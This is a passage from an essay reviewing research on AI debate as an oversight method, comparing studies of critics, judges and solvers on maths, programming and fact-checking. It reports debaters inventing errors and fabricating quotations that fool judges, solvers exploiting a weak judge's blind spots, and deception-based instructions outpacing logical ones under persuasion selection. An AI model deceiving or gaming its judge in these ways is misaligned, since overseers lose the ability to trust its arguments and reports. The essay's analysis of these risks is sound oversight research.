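The solver could improve while its judge got worse because reinforcement learning compares solutions with each other. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks cut those figures to 20% and 5%. A correct solution is still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training still favours it. As in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, false alarms do less damage to training than misses.

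This would be unacceptable in a fact-checker, because people use its verdicts directly. In the same example, the fact-checker's false-alarm rate would have risen from 10% to 80%. So a debate that is useful for training a solver can still be a terrible way to check claims.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the models and the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems and judge solutions well, which left it little to learn except persuasion. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team had to handicap the model by limiting each response to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Their own experiment used more capable models and harder problems, and it updated all of the model's weights.

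Those differences may well matter, but I would not treat the two results as opposites, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also took over when it could write at length.

Its 150-word limit may have done as much to prevent this as the harder problems did. Who speaks last probably matters too. The critic did in Wells and colleagues' four-turn version, whereas the extra turn that helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge gave the solver the last word. Wells and colleagues also ran each version only once, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

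### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They didn't train the models. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges in five combinations and tested them on programming problems or visual puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution.

The critic improved the judge's F1, averaged over correct and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge's false alarms hardly changed.

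The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where the critic didn't help, the judge did less checking than it did without one. For example, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

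Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge mostly adopted the critic's view, which is safe only while the critic is trying to be right. Unlike the other two teams, this one did not reward its critics for winning.

In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic fixed this. But selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

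One of their examples shows how a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. A program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the correct answer is 5, but the program's formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6 and said the formula worked in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

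The formula was wrong, but so were both critiques. The right answer is 5, because the first move always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average. The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so it had little chance to notice the critiques' mistake. The same mistake could have led it to reject a correct program.

The finding that an ordinary critic is good enough seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Different amounts of optimisation may explain this. Gould and colleagues mostly selected the best of 10 or 20 solutions, while reinforcement learning gives a solver hundreds of thousands of chances to find what a frozen critic overlooks. Gould and colleagues suggest that a stronger critic may become useful only once the solver has learned to beat the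 ordinary one. They also tested only 28 questions in their main experiments, so they could have missed a small benefit.

### Whether winning favours the truth

Kenton and colleagues tested the central assumption fairly directly by prompting the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training it did so, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the prompt, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. But when they prompted the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it was vague at first and often missed the solver's obvious errors. Later in training it invented errors, and the judge accepted them.

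In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to recognise correct solutions well when they rewarded it for its own correct verdicts. So being able to recognise correct solutions didn't make it easy to convince this judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models argue better for positions they hold. They questioned four models repeatedly about moral and other contested issues, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answers were consistent. When the models debated these questions, all four won more often while defending their own position. But when another model compared individual arguments with their authorship hidden, it rated arguments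 against the writer's own position as clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying is harder. But the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. If the debaters tended to share the judge's opinions, they would win more often with their own positions even if they argued no better for them. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment tests sincerity and can't show whether true claims win. When the models spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of six pairings, which adds evidence that having the last word helps.

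*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion and truth as goals. Two models debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, following instructions such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You invent data". After each tournament, the researchers dropped the worse half of the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the instructions that won debates, while the other kept those that helped the judge find the right answer.

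In 83% of the comparisons, instructions selected for persuasion had a smaller gap between the judge's accuracy on training questions and on new ones than instructions selected for truth, by as much as 13.9 percentage points. The judge's accuracy on new questions was also often as high or higher with the instructions selected for persuasion. This is encouraging, but a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean better performance. Instructions that score 70% on both sets are no better on new questions than instructions that score 80% on the training questions and 70% on the new ones. The training sets also had only 3 to 100 questions, so selecting for truth could easily produce instructions that fit only those questions. With 100 questions and a mid-sized model, the instructions selected for truth had a slightly smaller gap.

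Kenton and colleagues also found that their solver's gains in reward carried over better to new questions when it trained on the judge's verdicts than on correct answers. They suggest a less flattering reason for this. A judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific, so a trick that exploits those weaknesses would carry over well. In one of Reedi and colleagues' runs, instructions based on logic led for most of the 20 generations, but instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use persuasion as the only goal.

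### Facts that neither side can derive

A judge can settle a mathematical dispute by working out a step for itself. But if the solver writes that US unemployment was 6% in February 2020 and the critic replies that it was 3.5%, the judge can't tell by reasoning which is right. Irving and colleagues compare this to debating the result of a coin flip that nobody reveals. Language models make the problem worse because they can invent evidence. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' study failed to catch quotations that the critic had made up, even though it could read the problem they supposedly came from. A judge that had never seen the unemployment figures would be even easier to fool.

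This may be why looking things up matters so much for fact-checkers that use debate. ED2D's debaters could use Wikipedia, while SALF's had to argue from memory and missed most of the fakes.

Irving and colleagues' games suggest a way to bring in outside evidence with little effort. In one, two people argued over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything about the photo, but each could reveal only one pixel to the judge. If one player lied about a pixel's colour, the other could win by revealing it, so leaving it hidden amounted to admitting that the claim was true. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely hard.

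The rule that a persuader must name its source could also apply to a debate, with each side allowed to name one document for the judge to fetch. The judge could ignore any claim that neither side contested, so it would need at most two documents per dispute, however many claims the two sides made.

Debate works only if the critic can find the evidence. Using the same model for both sides makes them equally good at arguing, but it doesn't give them the same information. The persuader chooses the claim, can prepare for it, and may even have planted the page that the critic finds. It can also choose a claim that no reliable source has covered.

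The right verdict on some claims is "not enough information", but a debate that must have a winner can't reach it. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater that admits ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in early experiments and found that this did no better than the judge alone. But all their problems had answers, so a draw was never the right result. News stories would be a fairer test, especially ones where the critic has to show that the evidence doesn't exist yet.
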